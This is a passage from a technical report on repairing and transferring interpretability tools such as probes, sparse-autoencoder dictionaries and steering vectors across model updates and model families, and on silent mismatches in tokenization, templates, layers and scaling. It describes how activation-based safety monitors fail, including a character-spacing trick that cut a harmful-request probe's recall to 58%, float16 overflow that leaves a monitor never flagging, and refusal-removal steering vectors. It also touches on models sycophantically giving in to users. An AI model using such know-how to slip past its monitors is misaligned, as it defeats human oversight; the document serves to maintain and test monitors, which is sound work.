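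Duan tested repairs on 216 combinations from the staleness benchmark, covering all four monitors and three updates. For each combination, Duan tried the options in order from least to most demanding: no change, realignment, recalibrating the scores, fitting a new probe on a few labels, and full retraining. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. In 105 combinations, the probe hadn't degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so the more demanding methods were never needed.

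The privacy probes accounted for 51 of the repairs. Their best realigned versions had AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. If a probe falls from 0.855 to 0.715 and realignment raises it to 0.858, it has lost 0.140 and regained 0.143, a recovery of 102%. The harmfulness probes accounted for another 27 repairs and regained essentially all of their AUC.

Two controls show that it matters whether the paired activations come from the same text. In one, Duan replaced the map with a random rotation. In the other, Duan shuffled the pairs before fitting, so that each new activation was matched with an old one from a different prompt. The probes performed much worse under both controls than with no repair.

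The criterion for success was lenient. A probe whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.68 and returned to 0.71 would count as repaired after recovering only 11% of its loss. The privacy and harmfulness probes recovered far more, so the leniency probably makes little difference for them. The reliance on AUC is a more practical limitation, because a realigned monitor still needs a check of its false alarms and missed cases at the threshold it will use.

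Realignment also requires the old model, because it produces one of the two activations in each pair. This is easy if the old weights are still on disk. If a provider has withdrawn the model, realignment is possible only if someone saved its activations on a fixed set of prompts. Saving 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions takes only about 8 megabytes in a 16-bit format.

Shire and Kim point out that Duan doesn't say how to fit $A$. The choice matters because a full map for Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, contains 5.3 million numbers. With fewer pairs than dimensions, ordinary least squares can match every pair exactly and still fail on new text. Shire and Kim therefore test two methods that constrain the map. Ridge regression penalizes large entries, and orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections.

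A rotation may be too restrictive for mapping between two stages of one model's training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes whose performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps of model training. An affine map fitted on paired activations restored them to the level of newly trained probes in all nine cases, but a rotation alone undid only about half of the drift. The rest required a small non-rotational correction with a rank of roughly 16 to 64.

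The same work describes damage that no map can repair. One training objective pulled the model's activations toward a lossy reconstruction of themselves. Perplexity didn't change, but even newly trained probes were less accurate, so the activations had lost information the probes needed.

### Training an old dictionary further

Training a dictionary further on the new model's activations can repair it without the old model. The researchers who compared dictionaries for Mistral-7B's base and chat versions in 2024 also tried this, training the base dictionary on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens of the Pile, 0.6% of the 800 million they had used for the native chat dictionary.

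They tested the result on all tokens, including the extreme ones where the frozen dictionary had failed. It closely matched the native dictionary in loss, explained variance and squared error, and it used fewer features per token. This was their first attempt on Mistral, and they did no tuning. Training took about 19,500 steps, a tenth of the original number. The reduction in tokens was larger because they used batches of 256 activations instead of 4,096.

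They didn't test whether the features were still interpretable or whether each one kept its old meaning. Gupte and colleagues' experiments on repeated updates give some reason for caution, since further training restored most of the reconstruction quality but left Pythia's features less informative. An owner who wants to keep the labels could run the same text through the model with the old and new versions of the dictionary and compare each feature's activations.

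### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

The repairs so far apply to models with a shared history. A replacement from another developer may have a different width and tokenizer, and its axes have no connection to the old ones. Alpman and Altun tested whether a probe can still move to such a model without labels. They used orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best lines up two sets of points:

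1. Run the same sentences, called anchors, through both models and keep one activation per sentence from each.
2. Subtract each model's average activation, so that both sets of points are centered at zero.
3. For each sentence, multiply the target activation $b_i$ by the transpose of the source activation $a_i$, and add up the results to get $M = \sum_i b_i a_i^\top$.
4. Split $M$ into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, $M = USV^\top$ (the singular value decomposition).
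5. Drop the stretch. The map is $R = UV^\top$, and the probe's new weights are $Rw$.

Suppose the source activations of four anchors are $(2, 0)$, $(-2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the target activations are $(0, 2)$, $(0, -2)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The stretch factors are 8 and 2, and setting both to 1 leaves a 90-degree rotation. This rotation changes a probe's weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and the probe gives every anchor the same score as before.

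If the models differ in width, $R$ is not square and preserves lengths and angles only within the space the anchors span. After centering, 600 anchors span at most 599 dimensions, while the models have 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions.

Alpman and Altun used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which gives 30 ordered pairs of source and target. Their anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They read activations at the last token of the prompt, 60% of the way through each model. The AUCs below are for mean-difference probes, whose weights are simply the difference between the two class averages, on the 12 pairs among the first four models. The last column covers all six models and gives the number of labelled examples with which a new probe on the target does equally well:

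| Test | Target's own probe | Probe moved from another model | Above-chance AUC kept | Equivalent number of target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf (Helpful Harmless) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 19 |
| XSTest | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 4 or fewer |
| MATH-500 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 21 |

The 18 pairs involving Llama or OLMo gave similar results, keeping 87% to 99% of the above-chance AUC. For TruthfulQA, which tests the truth of statements, the figure depends on which probe the transferred one is compared with. A logistic probe trained on the target does better there than a mean-difference probe, and the transferred probe kept only 74% of the logistic probe's above-chance AUC.

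The results look less impressive when expressed as the number of labelled prompts a new probe would need to match them. On XSTest, aligning two models worked no better than labelling four prompts and fitting a new probe. Averaging the probes from several source models raised the number to 6 on XSTest, 27 on TruthfulQA and more than 64 on the other two datasets.

Transfer was much worse for sycophancy, where the probe had to predict whether the target model would change its answer to agree with the user. The target's own logistic probes had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for transferred ones. For mean-difference probes, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. As in the tests on refused knowledge, part of the problem is that the correct labels differ between models, because two models may give in to the user on different prompts.

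On prompts where the user pushed against a model's answer, Alpman and Altun attribute 98% of the mean-difference probes' loss to such disagreement. Across all 300 prompts, they attribute only 31% to it and the rest to a poorly mapped direction. These shares are rough because the test used only 32 claims and four models. But any label that depends on the model's own behavior has this problem, which a better map can't solve.

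### Why simpler probes and maps transferred better

Logistic probes were more accurate than mean-difference probes on some source models but usually transferred worse. On XSTest, transferred logistic probes had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.97 for mean-difference probes. On MATH-500, the AUCs were 0.70 for logistic probes and 0.78 for mean-difference probes.

The earlier probe with weights $(1, -1)$ suggests why. It uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. If the second coordinate in another model contains unrelated noise of the same size, subtracting it adds noise. The transferred probe then has only 71% of the class separation that a probe along the mean difference, $(2, 0)$, would have. Logistic regression relies on such corrections, and many of them use low-variance directions, which match poorly between models.

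These directions are also hard to estimate from a limited number of prompts. Alpman and Altun split the training prompts in half and fitted a probe to each half on the same model. The cosine similarity between the two probes was only 0.07 to 0.18 with a strong correction for variance, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 with the plain mean difference.

They also varied the correction gradually. On TruthfulQA, removing the last tenth of the correction lowered the AUC of the target's own probe from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised the transferred probe's AUC from 0.81 to 0.82. Tuning a probe for accuracy on the source model will therefore tend to produce one that transfers badly. One exception was a prompt-injection test whose wording differed from the training data, where logistic probes transferred better, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.78.

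The maps showed a similar pattern. Alpman and Altun compared Procrustes with ridge regression, whitening (which equalizes the variance in all directions before rotating) and several nonlinear maps. All the alternatives predicted anchor activations better than Procrustes, with cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 against 0.60. But probes moved with them had a typical AUC of 0.81 to 0.85 over the four tests, compared with 0.88 for Procrustes. Raising the number of anchors to 20,000 didn't change the ranking.

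Ridge regression loses accuracy because it shrinks directions with little variance. If two models have identical, independent coordinates, ridge regression multiplies a coordinate with variance $v$ by $v/(v + \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 10$, a coordinate with variance 100 keeps 91% of its size and one with variance 1 keeps 9%. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.91, 0.09)$, which rotates it by 39°. The anchor fit barely worsens, because the second coordinate contributes only 1% of the variance.

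In the real models, a quarter of the directions contained 97% of the variance in SQuAD text. But the other three quarters contained 20% of the squared length of the TruthfulQA probes and 40% for the MATH-500 probes. Ridge regression shrank the quarter with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most. Procrustes can't shrink anything within the space it covers, because step 5 sets every stretch factor to 1.

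This seems to conflict with *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, where a rotation was not enough. The difference may be because two stages of one model still agree in their low-variance directions, so a flexible map can learn a real correction there, while between unrelated models it mostly fits noise. No experiment has compared the same maps in both settings, so an owner has reason to try both a rotation and a flexible map.

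The choice of anchors can matter more than their number. When Alpman and Altun replaced the SQuAD sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and text in other languages, the logistic probes' AUC on the prompt-injection test rose from 0.84 to 0.94. A mixture of 600 anchors did better than 5,000 SQuAD sentences.

A transferred probe also needs a new threshold. Alpman and Altun first chose a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from a different dataset, but the transferred probe then flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. The target model's own probe flagged 27%, so the excess false alarms came mainly from the choice of calibration prompts. When they calibrated on safe XSTest prompts instead, the transferred probe caught 81% of the unsafe ones and the target model's own probe caught 86%.

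### Stitching models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues moved all three other kinds of artifact (dictionaries, probes and steering vectors) from small models to larger ones in the same family. They trained two affine maps together, one from the large model's activations $x_B$ to the small model's $x_A$ and one in the opposite direction:

$$x_A \approx P_\downarrow x_B + q_\downarrow, \qquad x_B \approx P_\uparrow x_A + q_\uparrow.$$

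The training also rewarded maps that undo each other. Such a connection between two models is called a stitch. To use the small model's dictionary on the large model, one maps the activation down, applies the dictionary and maps the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, the three steps amount to a single new dictionary with

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}P_\downarrow, \quad b'_{enc} = W_{enc}q_\downarrow + b_{enc}, \quad W'_{dec} = P_\uparrow W_{dec}, \quad b'_{dec} = P_\uparrow b_{dec} + q_\uparrow.$$

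Each feature keeps its number, so its old label is at least a starting point. But the new dictionaries were much worse than the originals:

| Dictionary moved from → to | FVU on source → target | Increase in loss on source → target |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 0.21 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.85 |

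An increase of 0.96 means GPT-2 medium gives the correct token, on a geometric average, 38% of its original probability. One limit is the small model's width. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model has 3,584, so the moved dictionary can't read or write in at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions.

The moved dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. For the larger Pythia model, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than a dictionary trained from scratch. Training the stitch took about 1% of the compute needed to train a full dictionary. This estimate assumes that the activations are already stored, so it excludes the compute needed to run the models.

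Feature labels still need checking after transfer. Features for sentence structure transferred fairly reliably, while those for particular meanings tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues also found a GPT-2 feature that reduced one attention head's activity in both models but increased another head's activity in the larger one.

Probes on the full residual stream transferred well, reaching similar accuracy to the larger Pythia model's own. The steering results varied more. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma answer in another language and moved them in both directions. These are the shares of answers in the intended language:

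| Language | 9B: own vector | 9B: vector from 2B | 2B: own vector | 2B: vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

Transfer worked best for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the stitch's training data. A squared-error objective gives little weight to directions that rarely vary, so the stitch probably mapped Greek and Czech poorly. Averages over languages can also mislead, as the French row shows. The moved vector far surpassed the 9B model's own French vector because the 9B model's vector hardly worked.

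Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well, especially from the small model to the large one. The transferred vectors never outperformed the target model's own, though some still had an effect. These vectors come from the last token of a chat prompt, but the stitch's training text contained no chat-template tokens. Chen and colleagues suspect that the stitch failed for this reason. The explanation is plausible but untested. Some instructions had only about ten examples, so noise may also have contributed.

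The *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* avoided part of this problem by including chat conversations in the training text for instruction-tuned models. It reports that vectors for removing refusals had similar effects after being moved between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, in either direction, but the test used only 15 responses at each steering strength. The paper also cites concurrent work with mixed or negative results for affine maps, so success with one Gemma pair doesn't establish that such maps work in general.

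The two studies apply their maps differently. Chen and colleagues multiply a steering vector by $P_\uparrow$ and leave out the constant $q_\uparrow$, while the other study's formula includes the constant. Leaving it out is correct for a difference between activations, because

$$(P_\uparrow x_1 + q_\uparrow) - (P_\uparrow x_2 + q_\uparrow) = P_\uparrow(x_1 - x_2).$$

Including it adds the same unrelated direction to every steering vector, and a short vector suffers most.

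Another method takes even less compute because it needs no activations. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fit a map between two models' unembedding matrices and use it to move steering vectors between different sizes of Llama 3 or GPT-2. Models with the same tokenizer have matching rows in these matrices, so the two rows for "cat" form one pair, and so on for 100,000 tokens.

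The method assumes that the middle layers use roughly the same axes as the unembedding. It would probably do little to repair an artifact that fine-tuning has broken. Lee and colleagues found that the relative positions of the token vectors were almost identical in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, so the map between two such versions would probably be close to the identity, even if the middle layers had changed.

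### Dictionaries and spaces shared by several models

An owner who expects many new models may save work by building one tool that accepts all of them. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same numbered features. Because the tokenizers differ, the researchers matched positions where all four models had read the same text.

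During training, each model's feature activations are scaled to the same total length and added together, and the features with the highest sums are used for all four models. Half of the time, the features are instead selected using a single randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. With only one model running, the dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries.

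Ognev and colleagues add a model later by training a new encoder and decoder that use the existing features. With this method, the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B did as well as it did with its own dictionary. A simple linear map from a new model into one of the original models retained only about two thirds of the explained variance. The encoder and decoder contain nearly all of a dictionary's parameters, and the original models have to run during training to determine which features should be active, so the method mainly saves the work of labelling features rather than computation.

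That saving is also incomplete, because only about 17% of the shared labels were clear in at least one model under the automatic test. These labels usually described the feature in the other models too. A feature's effect on the output was less consistent, with a correlation of 0.48 between models, so steering with it may have a different effect in another model even when its label transfers.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead map ordinary activations from different models into a shared 3,072-dimensional space. Each model has its own linear map into the space and another back out, and all the models share two small neural networks. They trained the system on four models, froze it and then added OLMo-2-7B by training only its two maps on unlabelled text. About 10,000 matched positions were enough to pair OLMo's activations with the other models' activations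 on the same text over 99% of the time.

Probes trained on the four original models had an average AUC of 0.966 on those models and, without any adjustment, 0.959 on OLMo. Some of these tests were easy. For example, the toxicity probe could distinguish toxic comments from news articles by style alone. On the bias test, the AUC was 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on the other models. Training a separate probe on OLMo would show whether the map or the model itself was responsible for the lower AUC.

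A dictionary trained in the shared space also worked on OLMo. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, and pairs that included OLMo shared no fewer than the rest. These results apply only to models that Kim and colleagues had selected as compatible. To test compatibility, they fitted a simple map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often the map could match activations on the same text. Each candidate succeeded either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time. This check needs no labels, so it would be a sensible first step before trying to move artifacts between unrelated models.

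### When refitting is simpler

Refitting a single probe is usually simpler than transferring it if the labelled prompts still exist, because refitting needs neither the old model nor a set of anchors. Alpman and Altun also recommend refitting, and reserve transfer for when the original data have been deleted, are private or belong to another company.

Even then, the owner needs some labelled examples to check that the transferred probe works. In the study's tests, 57 or fewer labelled examples were enough to train a new probe that matched one transferred from a single model, so a reasonably sized test set would often be enough to train a replacement. Starting a new probe from the transferred direction met the study's criterion for improvement in only one of four tests.

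Realignment makes more sense when there are many probes at the same layer, because one map can repair them all, while refitting needs labels for every property. It is also a good temporary repair when the model is updated before anyone can collect new labels.

Steering vectors can be recomputed from little data. Chen and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences per language, and the refusal vectors came from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, whereas the map for moving base-model vectors took ten million tokens. The steering strength has to be tested again whether the vectors are recomputed or mapped. Realigning a tuned lens would also save little, because training a new one requires no labels.

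Dictionaries, which take the most compute of the four tools to replace, are the main exception. After fine-tuning, the best-supported option is to train the old dictionary further on the new model and then check the labels of the features that matter. For a larger model in the same family, starting from a stitched dictionary takes less compute than starting from random weights.

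## Mismatches in tokenizer, template, layer and scaling

Before repairing an artifact, its owner should check that a change in the model's weights caused the failure. An artifact can fail even on its source model if a program tokenizes the text differently, takes activations from a different place in the network or scales them incorrectly. The activations usually still have the right width, so the software raises no error. Most of these mistakes are easy to catch by rerunning a few saved prompts and comparing the results with the original numbers.

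### Which token the probe reads

Suppose someone fits two probes on prompts such as "Turn off the alarm", with a start token in front. One probe reads the last token and the other reads position 3, counting from zero. Small changes in the setup move them to other tokens:

| Setup | Tokens | Last token | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | start, Turn, off, the, alarm | alarm | the |
| Start token missing | Turn, off, the, alarm | alarm | alarm |
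| Start token doubled | start, start, Turn, off, the, alarm | alarm | off |
| Different tokenizer | start, Turn, off, the, al, arm | arm | the |

A last-token probe can receive different activations from the same text if the template or tokenizer changes. If the text ends in "alarm" and both the chat template and the tokenizer add a start token, the probe still reads the activation at "alarm", but the earlier tokens that influence this activation have changed. If a different tokenizer splits the word into "al" and "arm", the probe reads the activation at "arm". Attention can carry information from "al" to that position, so the model may still process the word correctly, but the probe was not trained on such fragments.

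No one seems to have published a test of a probe, dictionary, lens or steering vector before and after changing one model's tokenizer. Tsatsos compared only models that split every prompt identically, and the transfer tests between model families changed the weights as well as the tokenizer.

The closest evidence comes from feeding a model text split into tokens in nonstandard ways, which its vocabulary allows but its tokenizer doesn't normally produce. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models keep much of their performance on such text, although models with only pretraining failed to continue it fluently. A probe's accuracy may drop more than the model's, because layers after the one the probe reads may correct for the nonstandard split.

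*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) has a measure that could help here. It takes the 1,000 most common English words, splits each at random 50 times, and compares the last-token activation with the one from the standard split. It first scales both activations to length 1, so the distance $d$ between them is related to their angle by

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

A distance of 0.5 thus corresponds to a cosine of 0.875. Someone planning a tokenizer change could run a probe on the same random splits and measure how often its classification changes. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) also uses splits into single characters, which would be a harder test.

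*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) comes close to testing a probe this way. Schwarz tested a probe for harmful requests in Qwen2.5-32B on 151 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. Schwarz then inserted a space between all adjacent characters, which forces the tokenizer to split the words but leaves the text readable to people. The AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.732. At a threshold that had caught 95% of the harmful requests, the probe now caught 58%. The model itself could still pick out the more harmful request in a pair 98% of the time.

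A length limit may explain much of this drop. The probe used only the first 64 tokens, and every spaced-out request was longer than that. After the change, both requests in 12 pairs received exactly the same score, probably because their first 64 tokens had become identical. No pair had received matching scores before the change. The maximum length therefore also has to match.

### Chat templates and prompt formats

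Some probes read a token of the chat template rather than the user's text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model will succeed at a task, and chooses the best position from the template's last few tokens. Its examples show how much these endings differ. If each piece is one token, then counting back from the end gives:

| Tokens from the end | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS |
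|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | newline | newline | "assistant" |
| 2 | "assistant" | marker that opens the reasoning | message-start marker |
| 3 | message-start marker | marker for the assistant's turn | message-end marker |
| 4 | newline | user's last token | user's last token |

With Qwen2.5's template, the fourth token from the end is a newline, but with the other two templates it is part of the user's text, so a probe that reads that position gets different content.

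Checking only the last token of a prompt can fail to reveal that a program left out the part of the template that opens the assistant's turn. A Qwen2.5 prompt ends with a newline token whether or not that part is included. Without it, the newline comes right after a message-end marker, so comparing the last five token IDs would reveal the difference.

Adding text in front of a word changes the activation that a probe reads at that word. Mei and Ma (2026) measured this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, using 27 dictionaries for eight models. They altered 1,000 prompts and compared activations at the same target token before and after each change. When they put the request in a format wrapper, for example by adding "Prompt:" in front, the overlap between the features active before and after was only 0.381. Two sets of 60 features with this overlap have about 33 in common.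 The overlap was 0.692 after adding punctuation and 0.776 after replacing a minor word.

Mei and Ma also trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the dictionary features of two of the models. The probes' AUC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, but 4.2% to 9.5% of their decisions changed.

Other probes have still worked well after rewording. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on one question format and tested it on four others, including corrupted text. Across 16 combinations of model and format, the AUC changed by 0.034 on average and 0.063 at most.

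But a probe can fail badly if the format of its training examples varies with the property it is meant to detect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a last-token probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish tests of a model from ordinary use, with benchmark questions as the tests and casual chats as the ordinary use. When Devbunova rewrote the chats as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Giving the chats a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

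Training the probe on both classes in both formats reduced the error to 7.2%. However, the training and test prompts came from the same four datasets, so the new probe may partly be detecting which dataset a prompt came from, and it could still fail on an unfamiliar format.

Editing the template changes the format of every prompt, so the probe's false positive and false negative rates need to be measured again at its threshold. Steering vectors also need retesting after a template edit. The mathematics vectors, for example, lost their effect in Llama's chat format.

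### Scaling and thresholds

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) describes a loading error that affected Llama Scope, a collection of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. These dictionaries take activations scaled to an average length of 64, the square root of the model's width. The one Luo and colleagues used also has a JumpReLU threshold of 0.3555. The published files include the information needed to rescale the activations and apply the threshold, but version 6.44.2 of SAELens, a library for loading dictionaries, did neither automatically. Luo and colleagues had to write both steps themselves, and report that leaving out either gives degenerate feature activations.

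The two omissions have opposite effects. Suppose the raw activations have an average length of 10, so the correct scaling multiplies them by 6.4. Ignoring biases, two features might behave as follows:

| Steps applied | Feature A (raw value 0.1) | Feature B (raw value 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling and threshold | 0.64 | off |
| Scaling only | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Threshold only | off | off |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.03 |

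Without the threshold, too many features are active. With the threshold but no scaling, too few are.

The start token can also distort the scaling. Luo and colleagues exclude it when they compute the average activation length, because its activation is abnormally long. If 99 tokens have activations of length 10 and the start token has one of length 310, including it raises the average to 13 and lowers the scaling factor from 6.4 to 4.9. A feature with a raw value of 0.06 then scales to 0.30 instead of 0.38 and falls below the threshold.

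Gemma Scope's published dictionaries already accept raw activations, so a user could make the opposite mistake and scale twice. Suppose the scaling constant is 50 and the original threshold was 0.5, so the published threshold is 25. A feature with a value of 40 should be on, but if the user divides the activations by 50, the value drops to 0.8, which is below the published threshold, and the feature switches off.

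The same can happen with a bias. During training, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the decoder bias from each activation before encoding it. Afterwards they built this step into the encoder bias:

$$W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc} = W_{enc}\,x + (b_{enc} - W_{enc}\,b_{dec}).$$

A loader that still subtracts $b_{dec}$ would subtract it twice. If a feature's encoder weights have a dot product of 1.0 with $x$ and 0.4 with $b_{dec}$, and its original encoder bias is zero, the correct value is 0.6, but the loader would return 0.2.

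Dictionaries differ in how they scale activations. In Mei and Ma's collection, the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B need no scaling. The Mistral dictionaries rescale every token's activation vector to the same length, and the Llama dictionaries use averages over a dataset. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, a guide to another dictionary library, notes that activations often need to be transformed before training, and users have to repeat the same transformation later.

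Counting active features is a quick check for a mismatch, because many dictionaries come with a published L0. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, a Hugging Face forum post, ShayanShamsi loaded a Gemma Scope dictionary with a stated L0 of 68 and counted the features with a value above 1. There were 5,245 at the first position and between 56 and 155 at each of the other 82 positions. The dictionary was trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, but ShayanShamsi was running the instruction-tuned version. Someone from Google replied that activations in instruction-tuned models generally have larger norms, so more features become active.

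This explains the moderately high counts, which average 105. The count at the first position probably results instead from the lack of start tokens in Gemma Scope's training data. Including this position raises the average to 167, so users should exclude it before comparing the average with the published figure. For a TopK dictionary, the reconstruction error is a better check than the count.

### One layer number, several vectors

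Hugging Face's transformers library returns a model's activations as a list of hidden states. In its code for Qwen2 and Llama, as Tsatsos explains, entry 0 is the embedding. The following entries contain the residual stream after each block, but the library applies the model's final normalisation to the last one. So if blocks are numbered from zero, the residual stream after block 8 is entry 9.

Dictionaries also differ in where they read the residual stream. Mei and Ma list the Mistral and GPT-2 dictionaries as reading it before a block, and the others as reading it after. "Layer 8" therefore means entry 9 of the hidden states for the Llama dictionary and entry 8 for the Mistral one, assuming the library numbers both models' hidden states the same way.

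The normalised last entry can be a bigger problem than an error of one layer. The earlier probe, with weights $(2, -1)$ and bias −0.5, gives the raw activations $(6, 8)$ and $(60, 80)$ scores of 3.5 and 39.5. Root-mean-square normalisation, which Qwen2 and Llama use, turns both activations into about $(0.85, 1.13)$ if the learned weights are all 1, so both score 0.07. A threshold chosen for raw activations would be meaningless when applied to these normalised ones.

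A lens that applies the final normalisation itself would normalise this entry twice. The final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so the weight would also be applied twice. A coordinate with a weight of 3 would be scaled up by a factor of 9 relative to one with a weight of 1, instead of the correct factor of 3.

In Tsatsos's study, the normalised entry affected only one of the eight test rounds for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one in which the selection procedure picked the last layer. It probably did little harm, because the probe received normalised activations in both training and testing. Tsatsos checked the convention in version 5.19.0 of the library, but the notebook did not pin a version, and a later session had version 5.20.1. Code that does not pin the version can start returning a different vector after a library update.

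Several hook points within one block can also have the same width. Schwarz adapted a probe design from a study that read each block's output, but fitted the new probes on the output of the normalisation step after attention. This is a valid choice, but a probe from either study would run at the other's hook point without an error. Lieberum and colleagues fitted their MLP dictionaries on the MLP's output after a normalisation step, but the dictionaries would also run on the output before that step, which has the same width.

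A user can check a dictionary's hook point by running the dictionary there and at neighbouring hook points. The reconstruction error should be lowest at the correct one. A probe can often get a plausible AUC at a neighbouring layer because the layers are similar, so the best check is to recompute its scores on a few saved prompts and compare them with the original scores.

### Weights that a library has rewritten

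TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights as it loads them in ways that preserve the output but change the activations. One option, mentioned earlier, removes the mean from everything that writes to the residual stream. This has no effect on predictions if the model's normalisation subtracts the mean anyway, as in GPT-2 and Pythia. A probe fitted on ordinary activations does notice the change. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of an activation's coordinates, the probe's score becomes

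$$w \cdot (x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}) + b = (w \cdot x + b) - \bar{x}\sum_i w_i.$$

For the activation $(1, 0.5)$ and the probe with weights $(2, -1)$, the average $\bar{x}$ is 0.75 and the weights sum to 1, so the score drops from 1 to 0.25. Since $\bar{x}$ differs from token to token, a new threshold can't fully correct the drop.

Another option, called folding, moves the learned weights of a normalisation step into the next matrix. If a tuned lens applies the final normalisation's weights itself but takes its unembedding matrix from a folded model, it applies those weights twice.

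Neither option changes the model's predictions, so a user has to compare the activations before and after loading to detect either one. If the coordinates of each token's activation average almost exactly zero, the library has probably centred the weights.

### Number formats and batch sizes

Two runs of a model can give slightly different activations even with the right tokens, hook point and scaling. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when the batch size (the number of prompts processed at once) changes, and this changes the rounding. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models, then varied the batch size and the number format.

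At the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications differed between the two runs. During generation, 12.9% differed where the runs had produced different text, but at most 0.15% differed where the text was the same. Small rounding differences can change which token the model ranks first, and the answers then diverge. In bfloat16, when only the batch size changed, the two runs had diverged by the twentieth token in 25% of cases.

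The verdicts therefore changed mainly because the text changed, not because the probe was faulty. A developer can tell these causes apart by saving the generated text and running it through both setups.

The number format can also stop a monitor from working at all. Float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded this limit. Every activation that Khatri recorded from the middle of the network onward became NaN ("not a number"). Checking whether NaN is greater than a threshold normally returns false, so a monitor could run without errors and never flag anything. A check for NaN and infinite values would catch this.

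OpenMOSS recommends 16-bit formats for collecting activations and uses float16 for Pythia because Pythia's developers trained it in that format. That reason doesn't apply to models trained in bfloat16, which covers a much larger range of values.

### Conversions and replaced files

Sometimes a user can't confirm that two files contain the same model. Schwarz ran 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B, but the available records did not show whether both came from the same weights. Schwarz therefore fitted a separate probe to each version and did not attribute differences between them to the lower precision.

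A user with both the 16-bit and 4-bit files can test whether the second was made from the first. If the conversion rounds each weight to the nearest of several values spaced 0.02 apart, every weight within the range of those values should end up within 0.01 of the original. An error of 0.05 in one of these weights would show that the files have different sources or that the conversion used another method. Small errors don't prove a match, because light fine-tuning can change weights by less than 0.01. A stricter test is to convert the 16-bit model again with the same software and settings, then compare the two 4-bit files.

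Short names can also hide a model's lineage. The models labeled "Llama 3.1 8B" and "Qwen 2.5 7B" in Schwarz's results tables are community versions whose publishers had modified how the models refuse requests. Schwarz explains this in the text, but someone who read only the tables might apply the probes to the developers' original models.

A repository's files can also change while its name stays the same, though no published study seems to have traced an artifact's failure to such a change. For example, if the owner adds a start-of-reasoning marker to the end of the chat template, a last-token probe will read a different token even though the weight files are identical. Comparing hashes of the tokenizer and template files would reveal the edit. But if the serving program supplies its own template, only the token IDs that reach the model will show the difference.

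## What artifact files record and what a standard would need

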